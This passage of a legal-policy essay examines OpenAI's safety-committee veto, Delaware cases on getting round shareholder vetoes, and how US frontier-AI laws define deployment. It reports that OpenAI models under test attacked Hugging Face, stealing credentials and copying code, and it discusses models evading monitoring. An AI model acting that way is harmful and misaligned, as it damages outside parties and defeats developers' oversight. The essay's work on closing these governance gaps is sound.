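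The coalition calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one and doubts that OpenAI remains committed to what the newer one leaves out. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that it includes internal practices that go beyond current law. These positions can be reconciled, because a company that faces penalties for breaking a policy has good reason to promise in it only what the law demands, and may still keep its other practices. However, California can fine OpenAI up to a million dollars for each failure to follow the newer framework, and no such penalty applies directly to the older policy's promises about internal use.

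Those promises may still have legal consequences. In November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the nonprofit and the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if Bonta wins, a lawsuit filed after the harm is a poor substitute for a committee that can stop a test in time to prevent it.

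The older framework is also out of date. It was supposed to specify safeguards for the Critical level before any model reached it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards as it needed them, but gave the company credit for pausing some training and testing. OpenAI seems not to have published a finished revision by early December.

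The delay illustrates why paragraph 11 lets the committee halt a release even when the thresholds permit it. A veto that applied only when a model failed the company's published standards would have been of little use for a Critical model, because the standards for that level did not yet exist. It would also have been unclear since May 2026 which of the two frameworks contained the "applicable" thresholds. Under paragraph 11, the committee can act without waiting for the Critical standards or deciding which framework applies.

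### The dispute over independence and the unpublished documents

In its first assessment, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025), the Not For Private Gain coalition called the approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, which would have given the nonprofit no more oversight of the company than a minority shareholder has. But it warned that the committee's powers were "either under-defined or further defined in nonpublic documents", and that directors who served on both boards would have divided loyalties. Kolter was then the only director who did not sit on both, so the other three members of his committee would be granting or refusing approval to a company they also helped to run.

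By September 2026 the coalition was more worried. It found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff, and it could not tell whether OpenAI had informed them of earlier failures to contain models during testing. OpenAI had said the committee would oversee its investigation of the July incident. The coalition also quoted testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the committee's role, but his description seems odd given that the nonprofit's directors can halt the company's releases.

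The nonprofit could address the staffing itself. Under paragraph 13, the company must supply the personnel and resources the nonprofit reasonably requires, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. This is stronger than a promise of adequate support, but it depends on a board with the same overlap of directors. The coalition complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, but Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, has since filled that role, joining on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, acknowledged that the appointment met the requirement but noted that nine of the eleven directors still served on both boards.

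Publishing a few documents would settle much of this argument. Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, so the first was due in about late October 2026. The coalition had asked OpenAI to describe in it the committee's resources and how and when the committee had used its powers. No report seems to have appeared by early December. A report that left out the committee might still comply, since the memorandum requires it to cover only progress towards the mission.

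The contract was not public as of September 2026 either, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it was still in force. Bonta's office should have a copy, because paragraph 9 of the memorandum requires OpenAI to provide one promptly, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it.

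## Shareholder vetoes in Delaware that a merger could bypass

OpenAI's memorandum protects the nonprofit against harmful charter changes "including by way of merger or otherwise", wording that closely resembles a phrase that decided a Delaware Supreme Court case in 1998. The charters of Delaware companies often give investors vetoes, and since at least 1989 companies have got around some of them by merging instead of amending the charter. Delaware courts would also interpret a deployment veto in a Delaware charter.

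### Class votes as vetoes

Most of these investors own preferred stock, which has rights that common stock lacks, such as being paid first if the company closes. The charter usually lists acts that the company cannot carry out without the consent of a stated proportion of the preferred holders, according to a Business Law Today guide for drafters. Lawyers call this a class vote, or a series vote if only one issue of preferred stock takes part. It gives the holders a veto over the listed acts, even if every other shareholder wants them to go ahead.

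These vetoes mostly restrict changes to shareholders' rights, and Delaware's corporation statute has a separate procedure for each way of making such changes. It has no procedure for releasing an AI model. The cases therefore apply most directly to attempts to remove a deployment veto from a charter, and only by analogy to whether a private preview counts as a release. Removal is a real danger because managers who cannot avoid triggering a well-drafted veto may still be able to replace the charter that contains it.

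### Warner: a veto on charter changes meets a merger

By 1989 Time had paid cash for about half of Warner Communications' common stock, and it planned to complete the purchase by merging a subsidiary into Warner. The merger would replace Warner's Series B preferred stock with new preferred stock in Time. A subsidiary of Chris-Craft Industries owned the Series B and claimed that two clauses gave it a separate vote on the merger. One required the approval of two-thirds of the shares to "alter or change any rights, preferences or limitations" of the preferred stock to its holders' detriment. The other required the same approval before Warner could "amend, alter or repeal" any part of its charter in a way that harmed the Series B.

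In *Warner Communications Inc. v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.*, Allen (1989), head of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, found that Chris-Craft had no veto over the merger of Time and Warner. The two companies accepted, for the sake of argument, that the exchange of shares in the merger would harm Chris-Craft. The merger would also lead to an amendment of Warner's charter, but Allen regarded this as tidying up once the old shares had gone. The harm came from the exchange, which the merger would bring about whether or not anyone amended the charter.

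His decision relied on the doctrine of independent legal significance, under which an act that complies with one section of the corporation statute is valid even if another section would have prevented the same result. Section 242 gives a class of shareholders a vote on charter amendments that harm its rights, while section 251, on mergers, gives no such vote. *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (Fioravanti, 2024) illustrates the doctrine with two older cases. In 1936 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company could not amend its charter to cancel dividends it already owed to preferred shareholders. In 1940 it let another company cancel such dividends through a merger.

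The doctrine does not stop a charter from adding a veto over mergers, so Allen had to decide whether Warner's charter had done so. He noted that the first clause closely matched the wording of section 242, and he thought its drafters must have known that section 242 does not cover mergers. Elsewhere, the charter gave the Series B a vote on mergers that would leave it ranking behind other shares. He inferred that the drafters had meant to cover only those mergers, though he admitted that this reading left the first clause with little effect. Similarly, if one clause of a deployment veto mentions licensing and the next does not, a court may take the omission as deliberate.

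Three years later the Court of Chancery considered a clause that covered changes made by charter amendment "or otherwise". According to Fioravanti, the court held that those last two words did not extend the veto to mergers, because the clause did not mention mergers while another clause did.

### Avatex: the words that worked

By 1998 Avatex's finances were so poor that its preferred holders alleged all of its value belonged to them. In April it created a subsidiary called Xetava, its own name spelled backwards, and the next day it announced that it would merge into Xetava. Xetava would survive, take the name Avatex and give the preferred holders common stock in place of their old shares. They would own about 73 per cent of the company and the common holders would own the rest. The old charter would cease to have any effect, and the preferred holders would lose their special rights.

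In *Elliott Associates, L.P. v. Avatex Corp* (1998), one group of shareholders, the First Series, could veto any amendment, alteration or repeal of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", that would materially harm its rights. The Court of Chancery held that this did not cover the merger. Chief Justice Veasey, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, disagreed.

Avatex had argued that the clause applied only if Avatex itself survived a merger with an amended charter. Veasey replied that the clause also mentioned "consolidation", although nobody had proposed one. In a consolidation, a new company replaces all the combining companies, so no old charter survives to be amended. He reasoned that the drafters must have wanted to protect the First Series when Avatex disappeared, as it would in this merger. He added that "repeal" described especially well what would happen to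 the charter.

Avatex had also issued Series A preferred stock, whose holders could veto an attempt by the company to "amend, alter, repeal or waive" a charter provision. Their clause did not mention mergers, and they had no class vote on the same transaction.

The First Series had no vote on a merger that gave its holders the same rights in a new company or paid them off in cash. A deployment veto could have a similar limit, so that the committee votes on a merger only if it would weaken the committee's power. An ordinary acquisition could then go ahead without the committee's approval.

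Lawyers call the courts' demand for clear words strict construction. In its older form, courts resolved any doubt about a special right against the preferred holder, because every extra right for preferred stock burdens the common stock. Veasey disapproved of the label in this context but kept the rule that such rights must be "clearly expressed and will not be presumed".

### Benchmark: a company merges with its own subsidiary

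The venture capital firm Benchmark Capital invested $25 million in Juniper Financial, a credit card issuer. CIBC, a Canadian bank, later invested $145 million and took control. In 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, partly to satisfy banking regulators, and only CIBC was willing to provide it. In return, CIBC would receive new preferred stock that ranked ahead of Benchmark's.

Juniper first considered amending its charter. When it realised that Benchmark and the other junior preferred holders could block an amendment, it formed a subsidiary that would merge into Juniper, which would survive with a new charter. The amount the junior holders were entitled to receive before the common holders in a liquidation would fall from about 115 million dollars to 15 million. After CIBC's investment, the junior holders' combined stake would fall from about 29 per cent to 7 per cent.

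The junior holders could veto anything that would "materially adversely change the rights, preferences and privileges" of their shares. They could also veto authorising or issuing shares that ranked equal to or above theirs. In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, Noble (2002) refused to stop the merger, which was due to take place the next day. He read the first clause as covering only charter amendments because it used much the same language as section 242. The second clause did not resemble the statute, and he called Benchmark's argument about it "appealing and rational", but he rejected it because general language was not enough to create a veto over a merger. The parties had negotiated the charter three years after the Avatex decision, and he treated them as knowing what the Supreme Court had told drafters to write.

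The charter also gave the junior holders a vote before Juniper merged into another company, unless that company was a wholly owned subsidiary. This exception is risky because a merger within a corporate group can replace the charter, though it must have looked harmless, since such mergers often change only paperwork. A deployment veto that exempts transfers within the developer's group has much the same weakness.

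Benchmark did win one point. Juniper planned to issue the new shares to CIBC after the merger under a separate contract, and Noble, reading "issue" literally, held that the second veto applied to that step. But CIBC could waive the veto unless the waiver would reduce the junior holders' "financial or economic rights". Noble thought this exception was ambiguous and resolved the ambiguity against Benchmark. A safety committee should find out early whether anyone can waive its veto, because that person may be the one who actually decides.

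Benchmark asked for a preliminary injunction, so Noble decided only whether it was likely to win at trial. He also gave weight to Juniper's prediction that without the money it would have to liquidate, leaving the junior holders with little or nothing. But his ruling on the charter did not depend on that prediction, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision for the reasons he gave.

### Greenmont: good wording and a second clause

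The charter of Mary's Gone Crackers, a maker of gluten-free baked goods, suggests that its drafters had learned from these cases. A majority of its Series B preferred stock had to approve twelve kinds of act, "whether by merger, recapitalization or otherwise", including any charter amendment and any action that changed the rights of the Series B. A separate clause let the holders of 51 per cent of all the preferred stock, Series A and Series B together, convert all of it into common stock.

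In February 2012 the company sought that conversion. It approached holders who had indicated their support, but not Greenmont Capital, a large Series B investor. Once the company had enough consents, all the preferred stock became common stock. Later the same day, the board amended the charter to remove the provisions on preferred stock. The company did not have approval from a majority of the Series B for either step.

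Parsons (2012), in *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc*, upheld both the conversion and the amendment. He reasoned that the conversion had not changed the rights of the Series B shares, because their terms allowed for it. The veto did not block the amendment, because the veto applied only while Series B shares were outstanding, and by then none were.

Greenmont argued that the two steps should be considered together. Parsons replied that Delaware courts generally consider corporate acts independently, as they occur, whereas a tax court applying a general anti-avoidance rule may ask what a series of steps was meant to achieve. A drafter who wants a Delaware court to treat connected steps as one event should therefore put an aggregation rule in the charter.

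A deployment veto could end in the same way. Suppose a charter gives a committee its veto for as long as a nonprofit holds certain special shares, and another clause lets the board buy those shares back. The board could end the veto by buying the shares, without amending the veto clause. Before the company adopts the charter, the drafter should look for every power that could end the veto and require the committee's consent to its use.

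### Trade Desk: a move to Nevada

The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required a two-thirds vote "to amend or repeal, or adopt any provision" inconsistent with certain protected articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation under section 266 of the Delaware statute, which required only a majority vote. The chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49 per cent of the votes. Both sides agreed that the Nevada charter would be inconsistent with some of the protected articles.

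A shareholder, Stephen Gunderson, argued that converting the company to a Nevada corporation needed a two-thirds vote. Fioravanti ruled that a majority was enough, because the clause Gunderson relied on described charter amendments under section 242 and did not mention mergers or conversions. Gunderson pointed out that the clause contained the word "repeal", and that the Supreme Court had treated the loss of Avatex's charter as a repeal. Fioravanti answered that the phrase about mergers in Avatex's charter had decided that case. Gunderson's lawyer had also conceded that the company could have moved to Nevada by merger without a two-thirds vote, which made it hard to explain why a conversion should need one.

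Gunderson argued that the earlier cases applied only to preferred stock. Fioravanti rejected this too, because Delaware courts also enforce a higher voting threshold only if the wording is clear and unambiguous. No Delaware court seems to have interpreted a safety committee's veto, but it would be unwise to expect a more generous reading.

The history of section 266 shows how a list of forbidden routes can go out of date. Until 2022 a conversion needed the consent of every shareholder, so a drafter had no reason to mention it. When the legislature lowered the requirement to a majority, it also provided that existing charter restrictions on mergers would apply to conversions unless the charter said otherwise. This sensible, specific anti-avoidance rule did not help Gunderson, because his clause did not restrict mergers. The rule also covers only companies incorporated before August 2022, so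 the drafter of a newer company's charter has to name conversions.

### Good faith and the argument over Benchmark

Delaware contracts, including charters, contain an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which a court can use to fill a gap. Under the usual test, from Katz v. Oak Industries (1986), it must be clear from what the parties wrote that they would have forbidden the act if they had thought to negotiate about it. Courts do not use the covenant to rewrite terms the parties agreed to. Gunderson relied on the covenant, but Fioravanti held that the legislature had already dealt with avoidance by conversion in the 2022 amendment.

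A broad promise in the charter may not do much better. Business Law Today describes a 2004 case, WatchMark v. ArgoGlobal, about a "no impairment" clause, which typically forbids a company to impair its preferred holders' rights. The court refused to use the clause to create vetoes that the charter did not list. This suggests that a general anti-avoidance rule of a sentence or two may not do much to protect a deployment veto. Such a rule would probably have a better chance if it gave the committee an express power, such as the power to treat any arrangement that gives outsiders access without review as a release.

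Law professor D. Gordon Smith thinks the courts should have been readier to help Benchmark. In *Independent Legal Significance, Good Faith, and the Interpretation of Venture Capital Contracts*, he argues that the decision appeared to elevate form over substance, because the parties had expressly prohibited the company from stripping Benchmark of its rights and had failed only to name a merger as a way of doing it. He also doubts that a drafter who wanted only the protection of section 242 would have paraphrased the statute when they could have copied it.

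Smith does not believe that strict reading will teach drafters to write complete contracts. All contracts have gaps, and Benchmark and its lawyers accepted a charter with this gap after the Delaware courts had warned preferred holders about it for decades. He suggests that the stronger party would at least have a reason to negotiate if courts were willing to apply the duty of good faith. Bratton's *Gaming Delaware*, a comment on Smith's article, compares the problem with Enron's trading in California, where the company sent electricity out of the state and brought it back to get around price caps.

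The usual reply is that sophisticated parties can write the terms they want. Benchmark managed more than two billion dollars and had made about fifty preferred stock investments in five years. Noble pointed out that its representative knew investors sometimes negotiated for votes on mergers. If a court adds a veto afterwards, it also changes the bargain for the other investors. Strine, as Chancellor of the Court of Chancery, made a related objection to a scholarly theory of preferred stock. He wrote that the theory's "bargained-for expectations" were "not in the written contract". Merger vetoes can also harm other shareholders. Smith himself recalls that when most American statutes required unanimous consent, one shareholder could hold up a merger that benefited everyone else.

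The reply is fairly convincing for mergers, because Delaware lawyers have been able to look up veto wording that works since 1998. No comparable line of cases settles what "release" or "deployment" includes for AI models. An unintended gap is therefore more likely in a deployment veto than it was in Benchmark's charter, which strengthens the case for using good faith to fill it, though a drafter still cannot count on a judge to agree.

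Delaware courts test directors' acts first for legal authority and then for fairness, and Fioravanti decided only the first question. Directors who arranged a merger to get rid of a safety committee might have the authority to do so and still breach their duties to the company. But a lawsuit about fairness could take years, and if the public downloads a model's weights in the meantime, nobody can recall them.

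### Naming the routes

The safest course is to name each route that could defeat the veto and then add "or otherwise". The named routes provide most of the protection. "Or otherwise" failed on its own in 1992, and Veasey did not need to decide what it added in 1998 because he could resolve the case on the word "consolidation". The phrase is still worth including because it does no harm and might cover a procedure that the legislature creates later.

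For a deployment veto in a Delaware charter, a clause to protect the veto itself might read:

> No act that would remove or weaken the committee's veto is valid without the committee's written consent, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, dissolution, transfer of assets, use of another power in this charter, or otherwise.

The clause covers "transfer of assets" because a developer could leave the charter unchanged and move its models to a company that has no committee. "Use of another power" addresses the problem Greenmont faced. The opening words exclude a merger that leaves the veto intact. The clause has no exception for subsidiaries.

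The drafter can write the trigger in the same way, defining external access by what it lets outsiders do and then adding "whether by download, interface, preview, licence or otherwise". Ending with "or a similar arrangement" would be weaker, because parties could dispute what counts as similar. In a case that Fioravanti discusses, a charter clause covered any "merger, business combination, or similar transaction". The video game company Activision Blizzard bought a holding company that owned 38 per cent of Activision Blizzard's stock. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the clause did not apply because the holding company was inert and therefore not a "business".

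## How American frontier AI laws define deploying a model

Judges have had little chance to interpret "deployment" of an AI model, but American legislators have defined it several times since 2024. Someone drafting a deployment veto can borrow their wording. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned certain uses and releases of dangerous models. Its successor SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. New York enacted a ban in December 2025 and replaced it with a duty to publish in March 2026. A bill in Congress would forbid deployment by developers that do not take part in a federal evaluation programme.

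Wording that is good enough for SB 53 may not be good enough for a board committee's deployment veto. A loophole in a duty to publish deprives the public of a document, while the same loophole in a veto could let a company deploy a model that nobody had approved.

### SB 1047: any use except training and testing

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) did not define "deploy". It would have banned two kinds of act if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. The first was using the model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or to compliance with the law. The second was making it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". The developer would have judged the risk, and the state's Attorney General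 could have sued if he disagreed. The bill was a ban rather than a veto because nobody would have had to approve a launch.

The same two acts would also have triggered duties before and after a launch. The developer would have had to assess the model beforehand, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. Within 30 days of the first such act, it would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. A deployment veto can likewise use one trigger for approval, notice and record-keeping, so management has fewer definitions to dispute.

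The rule on use covers every use of a model unless the purpose is exclusively to train or evaluate that same model or to comply with the law. A developer therefore can't avoid the rule by giving a use a new name. Using a model to write code for its successor would have been covered, because the exception doesn't extend to training a different model.

Changing "public" to "foreseeably public" would improve the hypothetical clause. The clause would then probably cover a gated preview if the developer could expect users to share their logins or pass on the weights.

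The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to their derivatives. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so a developer could not have avoided the bill by putting an old model inside a new product.

The definition handled fine-tuned copies less successfully. A copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning cost more than ten million dollars and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. If the fine-tuning cost more than ten million dollars and used more operations than that, the copy became a covered model in its own right. A copy fine-tuned for one million dollars fit neither description. It also did not count as an unmodified copy, and the category for other modifications excluded fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning a 100-million-dollar model typically costs less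 than a million dollars. Read literally, the definition therefore left out the most common kind of derivative unless someone had also combined it with other software. A court could have held that the copy was still the original covered model, but that would have made much of the list of derivatives unnecessary.

### SB 53: making a model available to a third party

SB 53, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This is a good functional definition. "Making available" covers an offer nobody has accepted yet, and "combination" covers a partner that builds the model into its own product, as Microsoft did with Bing. The definition excludes access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model.

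Deploying a model triggers mild requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, describes a "very light-touch approach". A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card with this information is enough. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, Google would have broken it by publishing the model's card three weeks after the "experimental" release, unless that release was primarily an evaluation.

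SB 53 contains something like an indirect ban. Large developers must write a safety framework and comply with it. If a company's framework forbids deployment without certain safeguards, the state can penalise the company for deploying without them, but the company chooses what its framework forbids.

### Four launches under the two Californian texts

If a developer sold early access to a model to 200 companies, SB 1047 would have treated this as commercial use, regardless of the number of customers. SB 53 probably covers it too, because the customers are third parties who pay in order to use the model. The developer might answer that it ran the preview to collect feedback, though a substantial price would make that hard to believe. SB 53 does not specify whether the developer's purpose or the customer's counts.

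An unpaid beta that the developer calls an evaluation is a closer case. If anyone can sign up, SB 1047 would have treated it as public use. If the developer selects the testers, the result depends on the rule about purpose, and a beta that also builds demand for the product is not exclusively an evaluation. The word "reasonable" would have let a court ask why the evaluation needed 50,000 testers. SB 53 allows commercial motives as long as evaluation is the main one. The developer's label is then some evidence of its purpose, which is awkward because the developer chooses the label.

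However, "exclusively" can be too strict. Before OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it gave early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the centre tested the model partly by using it to find new bugs in other people's software, which it would then disclose responsibly. This was a sensible test but also useful work, so a strict reader could deny that its purpose was exclusively evaluation. SB 53's exclusion would comfortably cover it. A veto could adopt "primary purpose" and limit the exemption in other ways, for example by restricting it to named testers who follow a written test plan and lose access on a fixed date.

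SB 1047 would have covered a developer giving its model to a subsidiary for ordinary business, since neither of its rules depended on a third party. SB 53 does depend on one but does not define "third party". A subsidiary is a separate legal person, but businesspeople often use the term for someone outside the corporate group, and SB 53's definition of "affiliate" does not settle whether a subsidiary counts. A drafter can remove the ambiguity by writing "any other person, including an affiliate".

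SB 1047 and SB 53 treat internal use differently. SB 1047 would have applied as soon as an engineer used a covered model to fix an ordinary program. This would have left little room for avoidance, but it would also have required a full assessment before some trivial uses. SB 53 does not count internal use as deployment, however extensive, and instead covers it through separate duties that depend on a vaguer threshold.

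### "Substantially modified" and "extensively internally"

SB 53 requires a transparency report for new models and for "substantially modified" versions of existing ones, but it does not define "substantially modified". A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers are also subject to the transparency report requirement, but they do not have to publish a framework, so no document has to define the phrase for them.

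Making a company write down its criteria is better than letting it decide case by case, but the company can still choose lenient criteria or change them later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. On a literal reading, a company could relax its test for "substantially modified", launch the next version without a report and publish the new test a few weeks later. The drafter of a deployment veto can prevent this by providing that a change to any threshold takes effect only when the committee holding the veto consents.

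The second phrase concerns use inside the company. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law gives no guidance on whether "extensively" refers to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply the company integrates it or how far it relies on the results. Five hundred programmers using a model for an afternoon looks like more extensive use than one team leaving it running unattended for a month with permission to change the company's code, though the team's use is probably more dangerous.

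A drafter could instead base the trigger on a model's permissions, for example by requiring a committee to approve internal use before the model can change production software, start a training run or act for more than a day without a person checking its work. These tests are cruder than "extensively", but engineers can apply them without legal advice.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. An earlier draft would have made the assessments public, but the legislature amended it to keep the summaries confidential. The requirement gives the state some information about internal use, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop it.

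### New York's amendments and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. That version drops the prohibition and largely copies SB 53, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Kwon and Casper report that it also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

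The amendments widened the law's coverage in one way and narrowed it in another. The original threshold for a frontier model was more than 10^26 training operations and over $100 million in computing costs. The legislature removed the cost test, which would have excluded more models as computation became cheaper. It also removed a test that covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The law therefore doesn't cover a student model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if it can do most of what its teacher can. The amended law counts fine-tuning and other "material modifications" towards the total, but this usually doesn't bring in distilled models, because a student is usually a new model rather than a modified version of its teacher.

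According to Cooley, the original distillation test had no lower limit, so it would have covered a tiny model that learned one harmless task from a frontier model. That may justify narrowing the test, but hardly justifies abolishing it. A deployment veto could exclude distilled models unless they score within a stated margin of the models they were distilled from on tests of dangerous capabilities.

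The amendments did add one new prohibition. A large developer may not "develop, deploy or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts and pays a fee. A developer can comply by completing the paperwork, so the prohibition does not prevent a dangerous launch. But the three verbs make the prohibition hard to avoid, because a company that keeps a model to itself is still developing or operating it. A drafter could use the same verbs for a duty to notify the committee and reserve the veto for a narrower set of acts.

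The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, combines a broad duty on developers with a narrow ban on deployment. Kwon and Casper explain that anyone developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce would have to take part in an evaluation programme and hand over materials, including model weights, on request. A developer that failed to comply could not deploy. But the bill defines deploying as releasing a model or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a company that broke the duty but used its model only internally.

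"Custody" is also an odd word for software that a customer can use without possessing. The reference to providing access presumably covers customers who send requests to the developer's servers. It is less clear whether storing the weights with an outside cloud company counts as deployment before any customer has access, since the cloud company physically holds the model but the developer may still control it. SB 53's "make available to a third party for use" avoids most of this difficulty because it depends on whether a third party can use the model, not on who holds the weights.

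### Why internal use escapes these laws

Kwon and Casper argue that these gaps arise because legislators borrowed the pattern of product regulation, in which a company develops something, finishes it and then sells it. Internal use does not follow that pattern. Staff may use versions that have fewer safeguards than the public ones and can read private code or start training runs. The company may also use such a model to build the next one, so decisions that no outsider sees can affect what it later releases.

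Kwon and Casper identify three gaps. One is that the scope of the laws is ambiguous, partly because a company can use a model for real work while researchers are still refining it, and can then describe the same activity as research or as operations. Another is that the checks are too static. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day throughout February, treating each adjustment as immaterial. By March the system's abilities may have changed a good deal. An aggregation rule would help if it compared the March system with the one assessed in January, not with the previous day's.

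The third gap is that regulators may not know an internal model exists, whereas customers, researchers and journalists notice a public launch. The federal bill would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. New York's register of developers partly solves this problem, but it does not list the models they use internally.

Their paper analyses the wording of laws and does not show that any company has exploited it. They acknowledge that a rule covering too much research could discourage useful experiments. Still, an incident six months later, in July 2026, gave their argument considerable support. Models that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and nothing in SB 53 required OpenAI to disclose it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which drew on Politico's reporting. Most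 of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or damage on a very large scale, whereas the attack involved stolen credentials and copied code.

OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. SB 1047 exempted training and evaluation from its rule on use, and SB 53 does not treat them as deployment. Politico said it was unclear whether the legislature could act before its session ended.

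OpenAI has said it learned that its models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's complaint against the company. A duty to notify a regulator or a committee is of little use if the company does not know what its models are doing, so a veto over internal testing also needs a monitoring requirement.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

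Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and its critics were arguing about one condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under the framework. One entry in the framework's table of safeguards for such models requires safeguards against misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment".

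That entry contains no further condition. But in the neighbouring column of its table, which explains the risks, OpenAI warns that a model that also has a "Long-range Autonomy capability" might get around the company's monitoring. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the safeguards column by itself and concluded that a High rating for cybersecurity was enough to require the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI had launched without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected this interpretation. In the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability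 with long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The critics have the stronger argument about the text, because the condition appears in the explanation of the risk and not in the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post published on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in this launch, also said that the framework "probably" requires misalignment safeguards at the High level for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's best argument is based on the requirement's purpose. The framework requires safeguards that minimise the "associated risk", and if that risk needs two abilities, a model with only one of them does not pose it. On the day of the launch, OpenAI used this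 argument to narrow a rule whose words seemed to cover its conduct, whereas tax authorities use purpose to extend a rule to conduct that its words miss.

OpenAI's reading also made the outcome depend on long-range autonomy, for which it acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations and relied on substitutes. In the system card, the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but it solved none of the tasks in an outside laboratory's test of multi-stage cyber operations. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it took a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. A veto clause should specify who has the burden of proof, for example by treating a condition as met until the developer shows that it is not.

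If the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it complied. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the event, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The committee's summary of the bill mentions no similar excuse for breaking the framework itself.

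The argument resumed after the Hugging Face attack. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). The attack involved later models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, but it does suggest that waiting for proof of autonomy before applying safeguards was risky.

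No regulator or court seems to have decided which reading was correct. In February 2026 the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the July attack, and the front page of the complaint does not cite SB 53. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in a later version of the framework, which it was still preparing in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its separate May framework for SB 53 applies largely to external deployment, which would make a similar complaint about internal safeguards harder to bring under that law.

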